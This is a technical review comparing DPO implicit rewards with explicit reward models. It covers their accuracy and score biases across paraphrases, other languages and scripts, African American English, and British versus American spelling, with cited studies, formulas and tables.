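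The experiments also gave different results on familiar data. Razin and colleagues found that explicit reward models led implicit ones by 10.6 points on new UltraFeedback pairs, whereas Lin and colleagues found almost no lead on held-out pairs from their training datasets. The amount of training data could explain the difference. Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 of UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 pairs for five passes, so much of the wording in the test pairs was probably new to the models. Lin and colleagues trained for only one or two passes. If this is the reason, more varied training data would reduce the implicit reward's disadvantage, though perhaps not for spellings that are rare in every preference dataset.

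### The gap remains without the reference model

Unlike an explicit reward, an implicit reward divides by the reference model's probability. If that division caused the difference in accuracy, an implicit reward trained without it should be about as accurate as an explicit one.

Razin and colleagues tested whether the reference model causes the gap between implicit and explicit reward models. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same UltraFeedback pairs, one with the usual implicit reward and the other with log π(y|x) alone, which leaves out the reference model. Both did worse than the explicit models on paraphrases and translations, and as well or better on mathematics and code. The reference model therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap.

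The mathematics of training makes this result less surprising. The reference model is frozen, so log π_ref(y|x) is a constant for each answer and its gradient is zero:

∇ ( β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] ) = β ∇ log π(y|x)

The reference model is part of the margin, so it affects how much weight a pair gets, but not which tokens an update pushes up or down. Removing it therefore leaves the implicit reward just as dependent on particular tokens.

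This doesn't contradict the drop in RewardBench accuracy that Lambert and colleagues found without reference models. They removed the reference model only after DPO training, whereas Razin and colleagues trained their model without one from the beginning.

The result is evidence against blaming the reference model's perplexity for accuracy gaps, but it says less about score bias, which can exist without an accuracy gap. The test also used a single starting model, and removing the reference term meant dropping β as well. (The usual implicit reward gave similar results at several values of β, so this probably matters little.)

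Razin and colleagues ruled out another explanation in the same way. An ordinary explicit model uses the hidden representation at the end of the answer, while an implicit reward depends on the representations before every token, which might be misleading because the answer is still incomplete. They trained an explicit model on the average representation over all the answer's tokens, and it kept its advantage on paraphrases and translations, so the remaining explanation is the difference in how the two kinds of model turn representations into a score.

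### Explicit models inherit word preferences

An explicit reward model still depends on the language model it started from, because it calculates its score from representations formed during pretraining. These may already favor some words over others. The explicit model also doesn't subtract the starting model's log-probability for each answer, as DPO does, so its scores don't all start at zero the way DPO's implicit rewards do.

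In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues studied ten leading explicit reward models, some built on Google's Gemma 2 and others on Meta's Llama 3. For 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. They then compared two groups of words from a list that psychologists had compiled. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

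The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The effect was medium-sized, with group averages differing by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based models.

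The underlying language models had the same preferences before reward training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the nouns. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. This match is between groups of words, so it doesn't establish that each word's reward follows its probability.

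Christian and colleagues compared the two language models over the whole vocabulary by building an implicit reward from them. The formula behind DPO works for any pair of models if one is treated as the reference model and the other as the policy. If p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is log(q/p), up to a scaling factor and a constant for each prompt.

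In practice, nonsense tokens dominate this score. If a meaningless token has a probability of 10⁻⁹ in Gemma and 10⁻⁷ in Llama, its log-ratio is 4.6. A word that goes from 0.1 to 0.6 has a log-ratio of only 1.8, although that change would be far more noticeable. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the token's average probability in the two models:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

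The nonsense token now scores about 0.0000002 and the ordinary word 0.63. To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to favor ten words associated with authority, and this score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried.

For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring token in the change from Gemma to Llama, and "Love" was the second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the difference mostly grew with model size.

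This weighting is useful for finding noticeable differences, but as a reward it would disadvantage rare spellings. Suppose training doubles the probability of "tonight" from 0.09 to 0.18 and that of "tonite" from 0.01 to 0.02. Their implicit rewards are equal, but their weighted scores are 0.094 and 0.010, so the common spelling gets nine times as much credit for the same relative change.

### How much preference data removes the difference?

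The ten public reward models had different developers and training data, which might have explained some of the differences. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own explicit models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. They used all 77,000 pairs in the Skywork dataset, and subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback dataset.

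In the Skywork run, the gap between Llama and Gemma was largest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. It narrowed over the next few checkpoints and stabilized about a third of the way through training without closing. Among the finished models, the source of the data mattered little, but more data narrowed the gap. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove it.

Other base models may need more preference data. In another experiment, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after training on 100,000 pairs. A large difference also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its word preferences too. Concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues, cited by Christian and colleagues,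 also found that differences between base models narrowed during preference training but didn't disappear.

Agency and communion words are ordinary English in standard spelling, so these results don't demonstrate a bias against dialect. But preference data contains many comparisons relevant to words like "freedom" and "love", and probably very few relevant to "tonite". If training on tens of thousands of pairs doesn't remove an inherited preference between common words, it may do even less to remove a preference between spellings.

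An inherited preference can also affect the final policy twice. The KL penalty already preserves the reference model's odds, and a reward model built on a similar language model may favor the same forms again. Suppose the reference model gives "tonight" odds of 9 to 1 and the explicit reward model scores it 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds by e, which makes them about 24 to 1. DPO also keeps the original 9 to 1 odds, but it has no separate reward model that could favor "tonight" again.

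Other studies also indicate that the base model influences rewards. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used 977 prompts with answers from eight language models and found that explicit reward models tend to rank answers from their own base model, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do. The effect remained after accounting for training data. This could matter for dialect answers, which would never get this small advantage if no base model writes much dialect.

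The choice of base model also affects accuracy. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that replacing Llama 3 with the best alternative of similar size improved explicit reward models by 3% to 14%. A difference of a few points between an explicit and an implicit reward is therefore weak evidence that one type is better, unless both started from the same language model, as they did in the experiments of Lin and colleagues and of Razin and colleagues.

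### Frequent words often get higher scores

An earlier study of the same ten models is more relevant to rare text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of single-word answers with how often each word occurs in English. More frequent words got significantly higher scores in all ten models when the question was about the "best" thing ever, in eight when it was about the "greatest", and in seven when it was about the "worst".

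Positive words are more common in English, which could produce this pattern for the first two questions. When the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but it appeared in eight for "worst". They suspect that the base model's preference for common words carries over into the reward, and say that this needs more research.

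The evidence for a general bias toward frequent words is therefore mixed. Frequent words may also be better answers to such broad questions, in ways that a measure of sentiment misses. Rare words can also score very well. A Gemma-based model gave one of its highest scores to "sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as complex as one's own.

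The published scores also show how an explicit model can treat different written forms of one word. A reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B scored "LOVE" at 3.25, "Love" at 2.67 and "love" at 2.28. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the difference between "LOVE" and "love" corresponds to a 72% preference for capitals. In the Gemma-based model from the same developer, "LOVE" was only about 0.2 ahead of "love". Capitals can express emphasis, so the forms aren't fully equivalent, and these are just two of the ten models. But the difference in the Llama-based model is larger than any reward difference between "tonight" and "tonite" in this report's examples, and it favors the form that is less common in ordinary writing.

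### Style and hedging

Explicit models can also react strongly to wording in complete answers. *One Bias After Another*, which found the length biases described earlier, tested five explicit models on questions with known answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Raters may reasonably care how confident an answer sounds, but the hedge doesn't make a correct answer wrong.

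The same reward models also scored text differently depending on how closely it resembled the style of particular language models. This bias is similar to the typicality bias in human ratings, except that resembling a language model's style could lower the reward as well as raise it.

Explicit models do have one practical advantage, which is that their score depends on a single vector. If a direction p in the space of representations corresponds to an unwanted feature, researchers can remove it before calculating the reward:

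h′ = h − ⟨p, h⟩ p

Here p has length 1. In the earlier two-number example, "tonight" was (1, 1) and "tonite" was (1, −1), where the second number represented spelling. Removing the direction (0, 1) turns both into (1, 0), so they get the same reward whatever weights the model has learned.

In a real model, researchers have to estimate the direction. *One Bias After Another* did this by subtracting the average representation of answers without a feature from the average of those with it. Removing the estimated direction reduced the biases related to length, hedging and the order of answers, with no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. The method worked much less well for the bias toward particular models' styles, which doesn't seem to lie along a single direction. A bias against a consistent respelling such as "tonite" might be simple enough to remove this way. A dialect also changes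 vocabulary and grammar, so a bias against it may be harder to remove, like the bias toward models' styles.

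## How well do implicit rewards work in other languages and scripts?

Implicit rewards are usually less accurate in other languages than in English, sometimes much less, as in Hindi and Persian. But explicit reward models lose about as much accuracy on the same tests, so DPO's reward formula is probably not the main cause. Most of this evidence is about accuracy gaps rather than whether the scores favor some languages over others, because the two answers in a test pair are nearly always in the same language.

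### The first broad test

For *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages, apparently counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. They ran the prompts and answers through Google Translate, checked the results by hand and removed examples that only make sense in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". This left 2,869 pairs per language.

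They tested explicit reward models, the implicit rewards of DPO-trained models, and generative judges, which are language models that read both answers and state which is better. Compared with English, scores fell by an average of 3% for the generative judges and by more than 8% for both explicit and implicit rewards. The largest drops were 6% for a generative judge and more than 13% for each of the other two kinds.

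The generative judges included GPT-4 Turbo and a model with 104 billion parameters, whereas the DPO models had 3 to 13 billion. The generative judges may therefore have done better because they were larger or more multilingual rather than because of the way they judge.

Tülu 2 13B DPO, the best DPO model in the test, can be compared more closely with Tülu 2.5 13B RM, an explicit reward model of the same size from the same institute. The table's resource classes run from 0 to 5, and class 5 languages have the most data.

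| Language | Script | Resource class | Tülu 2 13B DPO (implicit) | Tülu 2.5 13B RM (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Latin | 5 | 73.6% | 74.5% |
| Indonesian | Latin | 3 | 72.2% | 66.8% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 4 | 72.1% | 70.6% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 5 | 65.6% | 63.1% |
| Greek | Greek | 3 | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 4 | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| Persian | Arabic | 4 | 57.5% | 57.7% |
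| Average, all languages | | | 68.1% | 66.9% |

The implicit reward's accuracy is 14 points lower in Hindi than in German, and the explicit model's is 18 points lower. The explicit model did slightly better in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. The implicit reward did better in 14 of the other 16 languages, with its largest leads in Greek, Indonesian and Vietnamese.

Tülu 2.5 neither adds up log-ratios nor divides by a reference probability, so it should have performed better than it did if those operations caused most of the accuracy gap. The result also agrees with Razin and colleagues' French and Spanish tests, where explicit reward models lost more accuracy than implicit rewards.

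But the comparison between the two Tülu models isn't controlled. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of dialect bias in reward models, lists the explicit model's training data as a large mixture of preference datasets from the later Tülu 2.5 project. The two models were therefore probably trained on different preferences, which could hide a disadvantage of the implicit reward.

Most of the DPO model's loss in accuracy was in ordinary chat (20 points lower than in English) and safety (11 points lower). Its accuracy on reasoning rose by 1 point, perhaps because code and mathematics change little in translation. One of the explicit models, URM Llama 3.1 8B, lost about as much in ordinary chat (21 points).

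### Script and resource level

Accuracy averaged over all the reward models was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%). Gureja and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the amount of data available for a language and was higher for Latin and Cyrillic scripts than for most others.

Script predicts the DPO model's scores better than resource class does. The model's published scores average 71.0% over the 14 languages in Latin or Cyrillic script and 63.1% over the eight in other scripts. (The explicit Tülu model averages 70.7% and 60.2%.) The difference remains among languages in the same resource class. In class 3, Indonesian, Romanian and Ukrainian average 71.2%, while Arabic, Greek and Hebrew average 62.3%. Some languages are exceptions, such as Turkish, which uses the Latin script but scored only 62.6%.

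Script affects how many tokens a text needs, but the number of bytes per letter can't explain this pattern. Greek, Hebrew and Arabic letters take two bytes each in UTF-8, just like Cyrillic ones, yet the DPO model was far more accurate in Russian than in any language written in those scripts. A tokenizer could still split Greek more finely than Russian if it had seen less Greek.

Even then, extra tokens alone shouldn't change which of two answers in the same language ranks higher. Token counts would have to cause any harm in some other way, for example by making the language harder to learn.

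A simpler explanation is that the underlying language model is worse at some languages, which would affect any reward built on it. The model would usually also assign lower probability to text in those languages, so accuracy and probability could fall together without low probability being the cause.

### How much of the gap comes from translation?

A bad translation can make the better answer look worse. To estimate the effect, Gureja and colleagues compared Google Translate with NLLB 3.3B, an open model they considered weaker. Accuracy was 1% to 3% higher with Google Translate. Better translations might recover part of the loss of more than 8%, but this test doesn't show how much human translations would help.

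They also asked native speakers to choose the better answer in a sample of translated pairs. After corrections, the speakers agreed with the benchmark's labels on 98.0% of pairs in Spanish, 95.3% in Indonesian and 94.2% in Hindi. Many of the original disagreements were unrelated to translation. In the safety questions, for instance, some people had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal.

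Wrong labels at these rates would lower measured accuracy only slightly. Suppose a reward ranks 73% of pairs correctly in both Spanish and Hindi, but 2% of the Spanish labels and 6% of the Hindi labels are wrong. Its measured accuracy would be about 72% in Spanish and 70% in Hindi. The Tülu DPO model scored 72.1% and 59.4%. A stiff translation could still confuse a model without confusing a person, so translation may matter more than this calculation suggests.

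One part of the benchmark uses translations between English and either German or Chinese that people had already rated, rather than output from Google Translate. The reward model has to pick the better of two translations. The DPO model was right in 78% of pairs when the translations were in German or Chinese, but only 64% when they were in English. The explicit Tülu reward model scored 78% on translations into German or Chinese and 74% on those into English.

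An implicit reward can therefore be more accurate outside English, at least on this task. However, the pairs differ between directions, and the translations into English may have been harder to tell apart. The German and Chinese translations were also all made from English text, which may have helped.

### Scoring answers against an English instruction

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, found signs that the language of the prompt matters. They started from a Llama 3 8B model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on English preferences. They wanted to use its implicit reward to label answers in other languages, so they could train on those languages without collecting new preferences.

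Their main version, the cross-lingual reward, leaves the answer in its own language but replaces the prompt with an English one:

β log[π(y | English prompt)/π_ref(y | English prompt)] − α|y|

The English prompt begins with an instruction to answer only in the target language. The last term penalizes the answer's length |y|, and α is chosen separately for each language so that preferred and rejected answers have similar lengths on average.

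They compared this with the ordinary implicit reward, which uses the prompt in its original language, and with a version in which a language model first translates the answer into English. Both have the same kind of length penalty. They also tested an explicit reward model, Tülu 2.5 13B, which its developers had trained on multilingual conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The table shows how often each reward agreed with GPT-4o about which answer was better.

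| Reward | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, original prompt | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Implicit, English prompt | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Implicit, answer translated into English | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Explicit | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Outside English, the implicit reward averaged 0.56 with the original prompt and 0.65 with the English one. The answers and their tokens were the same in both cases, so token counts can't explain this difference. The English-trained reward seems to have had trouble connecting the answer to a prompt in another language. (Razin and colleagues kept their prompts in English, so their tests may understate the accuracy gap for someone who writes in French or Spanish.)

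Some of the improvement with the English prompt could also come simply from rejecting answers in the wrong language. The prompt explicitly specifies that the answer should be in the target language, and GPT-4o's instructions include this as part of a good answer.

Translating the answers into English lowered accuracy to about the level of guessing, whereas it should have raised accuracy if unfamiliar words in the answers were the whole problem. Yang and colleagues suspect that the translations distorted the answers, in which case the result is weak evidence about the effect of the original words.

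The way the test pairs were selected probably makes the drop from English look larger than it is. The model wrote ten answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest cross-lingual reward formed one of the 100 test pairs for each language. In English, all three implicit rewards are identical, so the 0.71 is for pairs selected with the same reward that was tested. In the other languages, the ordinary implicit reward was tested on pairs selected with a different reward, and it may have given the two answers in some pairs nearly equal scores.

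The cross-lingual reward's drop from 0.71 to 0.65 is the fairer measure, because that reward was tested on its own choices in every language. But with only 100 English pairs and a standard error of about 0.05 for a single language, a difference of that size could easily be chance. All the figures also depend on GPT-4o's judgments, which may be less reliable in some languages than in others.

A training experiment avoids the selection problem, because each reward chose its own pairs. Yang and colleagues trained the model for one round on the labels from each reward and compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Before training, the length-corrected win rate, averaged over the four languages other than English, was 11.0%. Training raised it to 12.5% with the original prompts and 15.5% with the English prompts, but lowered it to 7.3% with translated answers. This supports the advantage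 of English prompts, although the judge was again a language model (GPT-4).

In a separate experiment with Bengali, Swahili and Thai, they reported win rates but not how often the reward picked the better answer. After two rounds with the cross-lingual reward, the length-corrected win rate rose from 3.0% to 7.9% in Bengali and from 10.3% to 23.2% in Thai, but only from 2.6% to 3.2% in Swahili. The Swahili reward may have been inaccurate, or the model may have written too few good Swahili answers to choose from. Training also directly raised the probability of the chosen answers, so some of the gains could have come from practice in the language rather than accurate rewards.

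### Is English-only preference data the problem?

Another possible cause is that most preference data is in English, though an explicit reward model trained only on English preferences can still do well in many languages. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) measured 88.2% accuracy on M-RewardBench for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a multilingual language model trained on English preferences.

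The explicit reward model scored between 90% and 91% in German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, and its overall average implies about 87% in the other languages. The Tülu DPO model's accuracy dropped almost twice as much, from an average of 72.5% in those six languages to 66.5% in the rest. The explicit model's smaller drop shows that English-only preference data doesn't have to cause a large accuracy gap if the underlying model knows the languages well. However, an implicit reward might transfer less well because it depends more on particular tokens.

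Zhang and colleagues also compared their DPO-trained models with the model that Yang and colleagues trained using cross-lingual rewards. Yang's model scored lower on most tests of language and knowledge, but it came from a different base model, so the comparison can't show which kind of reward gave better labels.

Training on preferences in other languages may still help. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes an explicit reward model trained only on the multilingual part of a dataset, which scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, an English benchmark. A model trained on the English parts scored 79.9%. The multilingual and English data contain different tasks, so language may not explain the difference in scores, but preference learning evidently transfers from other languages to English as well as from English to other languages.

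The accuracy of implicit rewards also depends on how a model learns from multilingual data. Pokharel and colleagues used the same translation data to compare DPO with their own method, which gives noisy pairs less weight. Their method's implicit reward was 16% more accurate than DPO's on average, and it was more accurate in every language they tested except English. At least part of DPO's inaccuracy in those languages therefore came from how it used the training pairs.

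Some languages have hardly any preference data. *Relic* (2025) identifies this as a central difficulty in testing reward models for the Indian languages Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia.

### Higher scores in less-resourced languages

Explicit reward models often give higher scores in languages with less data. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) used four explicit reward models to score the same content in 23 languages. The average score rose as a language's share of web text fell, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Standardized averages ranged from −0.54 for English to 0.54 for Greek.

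Zhou and colleagues also measured each answer's total log-probability under the language model that the reward model was trained from. Languages with less likely answers got higher scores, the opposite of what a general penalty for high perplexity would produce. Within a single language, though, less likely chat answers tended to get lower scores. Longer answers generally have lower total log-probability, so length may explain some of that pattern.

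These differences are not score bias in the sense used here, because the prompts were also in different languages, and rewards for different prompts aren't directly comparable.

The choice of answers may also have contributed, because Zhou and colleagues scored the worse answer from each pair. A reward model that is bad at spotting faults in Greek would give poor Greek answers scores closer to the average, so it would seem to favor Greek. Their results include some large drops in accuracy, although they describe it as high and stable across languages. For example, URM Llama 3.1 8B ranked 97% of ordinary chat pairs correctly in English and 56% in Hebrew.

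Zhang and colleagues found much smaller differences between languages. When they scored answers that a model had written in seven European languages, the average scores differed by at most 0.9, compared with a typical spread of about 6 within each language. All seven languages use the Latin script and have plenty of data, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The differences matter when someone uses a single cutoff for every language. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the share of answers above a fixed cutoff differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. They didn't test DPO models, but an implicit reward would have the same problem. *MPO* (2025), a paper on safety training in several languages, avoids this problem by using the margin between safe and unsafe answers within each language.

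### Newer benchmarks leave out DPO models

Scores on M-RewardBench have risen since 2024, when the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 83.5%. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported 90.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model acting as a generative judge. Its average in the six western European languages was less than one percentage point higher than in the other languages.

These results provide little evidence about the least-resourced languages, because Gureja and colleagues class every language in M-RewardBench as high- or mid-resource. Other benchmarks cover a wider range of languages. According to *mR3* (2025), a paper on multilingual reward models, the main part of MM-Eval covers 18 languages and an additional part covers 122. *Lost in Translation* (2026) extends a test of reward models for images and text to 25 languages.

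Newer benchmarks also rely less on translated answers. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had models write answers directly in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba, and asked people fluent in each language to compare them. The best of 12 generative judges matched the human verdicts 68.8% of the time, compared with 66.0% for a baseline that always gave the most common verdict. People could also declare a tie, and did so in 95% of safety comparisons, so these figures aren't comparable with M-RewardBench's. Each language other than English has at most 20 prompts, which limits what the benchmark can show about any one of them.

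None of these newer evaluations appears to include the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model, so the broadest evidence on implicit rewards in other languages still comes from the small DPO models that Gureja and colleagues tested in 2024. The best of them scored 68.1%, more than 20 points below the best recent judge, but much of that difference could come from newer base models. Researchers could check this by training an implicit and an explicit reward from the same recent multilingual model on the same preferences, then testing both on answers written by native speakers.

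## Do reward models penalize dialects and nonstandard spelling?

When software converts a standard English answer into African American English, reward models usually score the converted answer lower, and so do DPO's implicit rewards. But on pairs of standard and dialect text that people wrote, four of five DPO models scored the dialect version higher, even though language models assign much lower probability to such text. Low probability alone therefore doesn't explain when reward models penalize dialect.

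### Five DPO models and African American English

*Rejected Dialects* provides the most direct evidence, because five of the 17 reward models it tested use DPO's implicit reward. The researchers removed examples containing code from RewardBench and kept 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used rules to convert the prompts and answers into African American English, which they call African American Language. Some rules change the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and others change spellings to match pronunciation.

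All 17 models ranked fewer pairs correctly when the prompts and answers were in dialect. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 12 models. The average drop was 3.8 points for the DPO models and 4.0 for the explicit reward models, so the drop doesn't seem to be specific to implicit rewards.

Some of the errors are more serious than a difference of a few points suggests. In one pair, the user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN; the better answer is a refusal and the worse one is "1234". The DPO model Matter 0.1 preferred the refusal when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred "1234" when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the answers were also in dialect.

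To measure score bias, the researchers compared the scores of the standard and dialect versions of the same answer to the same prompt. Because the prompt is fixed, log Z(x) cancels, so the comparison is a fair test of an implicit reward. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where positive numbers mean the standard version scored higher.

| Reward model | Accuracy change in dialect (points) | Score gap, dialect prompt | Score gap, standard prompt | Score gap, human-written pairs |
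|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B (DPO) | −2 | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.14 |
| Matter 0.1 7B (DPO) | −1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | −0.44 |
| SOLAR 10.7B (DPO) | −5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Tülu 2 7B (DPO) | −5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.49 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat (DPO) | −6 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Average of the five DPO models | −3.8 | 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.28 |
| Average of the 12 explicit models | −4.0 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

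With the converted answers, every model preferred standard English, even when the prompt was in dialect. Dividing by the reference model's probability therefore doesn't guarantee a fair score after training. The dialect versions may have needed more tokens, but token counts are unlikely to be the main cause. Explicit reward models don't add up rewards over tokens, yet they showed larger gaps between standard English and dialect.

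Training a chatbot on these rewards would steer it toward standard English, which some users may want. *Rejected Dialects* cites a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

The converted answers may not be a good substitute for real dialect. Linguistics students who speak African American English gave the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A classifier that estimates how closely text resembles the dialect gave the preferred answers an average of 0.06 before conversion and 0.10 after, compared with 0.39 for human-written dialect text. The reward models may have been reacting in part to strange errors in mostly standard text.

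### Human-written dialect gives a different result

The last column of the table comes from 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets in African American English with standard English versions by human translators. They aren't answers to anything, so the researchers gave the reward models an empty prompt. The explicit models were split, with an average gap close to zero, while four of the five DPO models scored the dialect version higher. (The exception, Qwen, is also the model family whose reference model was poorly documented in RewardBench. The researchers reused RewardBench's scoring code, so this result may involve the wrong reference.)

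Yang measured perplexity on the collection of tweets that supplied 2,019 of these pairs. In a typical pair, the dialect version's perplexity per token was 2.9 times the standard version's, and the dialect version was harder for language models to predict in 92% of pairs. If implicit rewards simply penalized unlikely text, the DPO models should have strongly preferred the standard versions. Yang used newer language models than those behind the five DPO models, but a difference this large probably exists in the older ones too.

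*Rejected Dialects* also calculated whether scores rose or fell across all the human-written texts as the text became more like African American English. They rose in all five DPO models and fell in nine of the 12 explicit reward models. Every text had the same empty prompt, so log Z(x) can't explain this difference.

Length might explain why dialect tweets score well. Rewriting a tweet in standard English often means restoring words that the dialect leaves out, and each extra token lowers the implicit reward if the average log-ratio is negative. Short, informal tweets would then score well whatever their dialect. Tweets with no prompt are also very different from the conversations that reward models are trained on, so the result doesn't establish that DPO favors dialect in ordinary use.

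### Harder to predict, harder to learn from

Yang found that nine base models' average loss on reasoning problems was 0.56 nats per token higher for the African American English versions than for the standard ones, which corresponds to about 75% higher perplexity. For a 100-token text with that difference, a reference-free reward at β = 0.1 would be 5.6 lower for the dialect version, equivalent to more than 99% of raters choosing the standard one. An implicit reward would be zero for both versions at the start of training.

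Splitting the text into single characters didn't close the gaps in accuracy or uncertainty, as described earlier. A simple classifier could still identify the dialect from a model's hidden representation. It was right at least 99% of the time with normal tokens and 86% to almost 100% with characters. The classifier uses a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, much as an explicit reward model does, so such a reward model could easily learn to reward or penalize a dialect, however the tokenizer splits it.

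Yang's measurements of gradients are more relevant to DPO. The gradient of a text's log-probability describes how changing each of the model's weights would make the text more or less likely. One DPO update on a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ changes the implicit reward of another answer ȳ by approximately

Δr(x̄,ȳ) ≈ ηgβ² ⟨ ∇log π(ȳ|x̄), ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ⟩

This is the earlier formula for implicit rewards without the assumption that hidden representations stay fixed. If the gradients of a standard answer and its dialect version point in different directions, training on one has less effect on the reward of the other.

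Yang compared these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The standard and dialect versions of the same problem averaged 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. Randomly deleting 15% of a problem's characters had almost the same effect as changing the dialect.

DPO training on standard English may therefore transfer poorly to dialect. However, the formula uses the difference between the gradients for the preferred and rejected answers, so whatever the answers share cancels, including the general features of standard English. Yang compared single texts, not these differences, so the results don't show how much of a preference would transfer.

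### When only the question is in dialect

Yang also tested ten explicit reward models. She gave each one a reasoning problem with its correct answer, then rewrote the problem in African American English and kept the answer the same. Averaged over the models, the reward was 0.43 higher with the standard version for algorithm problems, but 0.08 lower for logic and 0.14 lower for planning. For mathematics, the difference of 0.04 wasn't statistically significant.

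The models also differed in which problems they favored. One built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B favored the standard problems by 0.41, while another from the same developer, built on the instruction-tuned version, favored the dialect problems by 0.19.

A simple perplexity penalty would have favored standard English in all four tasks. The results don't necessarily conflict with those of *Rejected Dialects*, where every model preferred the standard version of the converted answers. That study changed the answer and kept the prompt fixed, whereas Yang changed the prompt and kept the answer fixed. A reward model could prefer standard answers and have no consistent preference about how people write their questions.

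Some of Yang's gaps may also be arbitrary, because rewards for different questions aren't directly comparable, even in an explicit model.

With an implicit reward, the same test could mislead even after perfect training. Suppose β is 1 and the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reference model solves a problem 80% of the time in standard English and 60% of the time in dialect. Then log Z(x) is 0.86 for the standard problem and 0.71 for the dialect one, so the correct answer's implicit reward is 0.14 with the standard problem and 0.29 with the dialect one. The reward would appear to favor dialect only because the reference model was worse at it.

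In a separate test, Yang scored single tokens as answers to one question, "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored an average of 0.55 higher than tokens found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This is further evidence against a penalty on all dialect words. But the tokens aren't different spellings of the same words, and "Calculate" doesn't suit the question in any dialect.

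### British and American spelling

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, came closer to isolating spelling. They compared British and American versions of sentences that differ in only one word or phrase. Some differ in spelling, such as "-ise" and "-ize", and others in vocabulary. In their main test, both versions of a sentence had the same number of tokens. They used five model families, each with a base model and a post-trained one.

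All ten models found the British versions harder to predict, and in every family the gap was larger after post-training. This can be turned into a statement about log-ratios. If both versions have T tokens, then

log-ratio of American version − log-ratio of British version = T × (British gap after post-training − British gap before)

where the gap is the extra loss per token. For example, if the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.07 nats in a 20-token sentence, the American version's log-ratio is 0.4 higher. At β = 0.1, that would be a reward difference of 0.04.

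So a reward that treated the base model as the reference and the post-trained model as the policy would tend to favor American forms. It wouldn't be DPO's implicit reward, though, because post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning and sometimes other methods, and because the sentences had no prompt. Many existing gaps would also grow if post-training simply made the models more confident in their first choices, whether or not anyone preferred American English.

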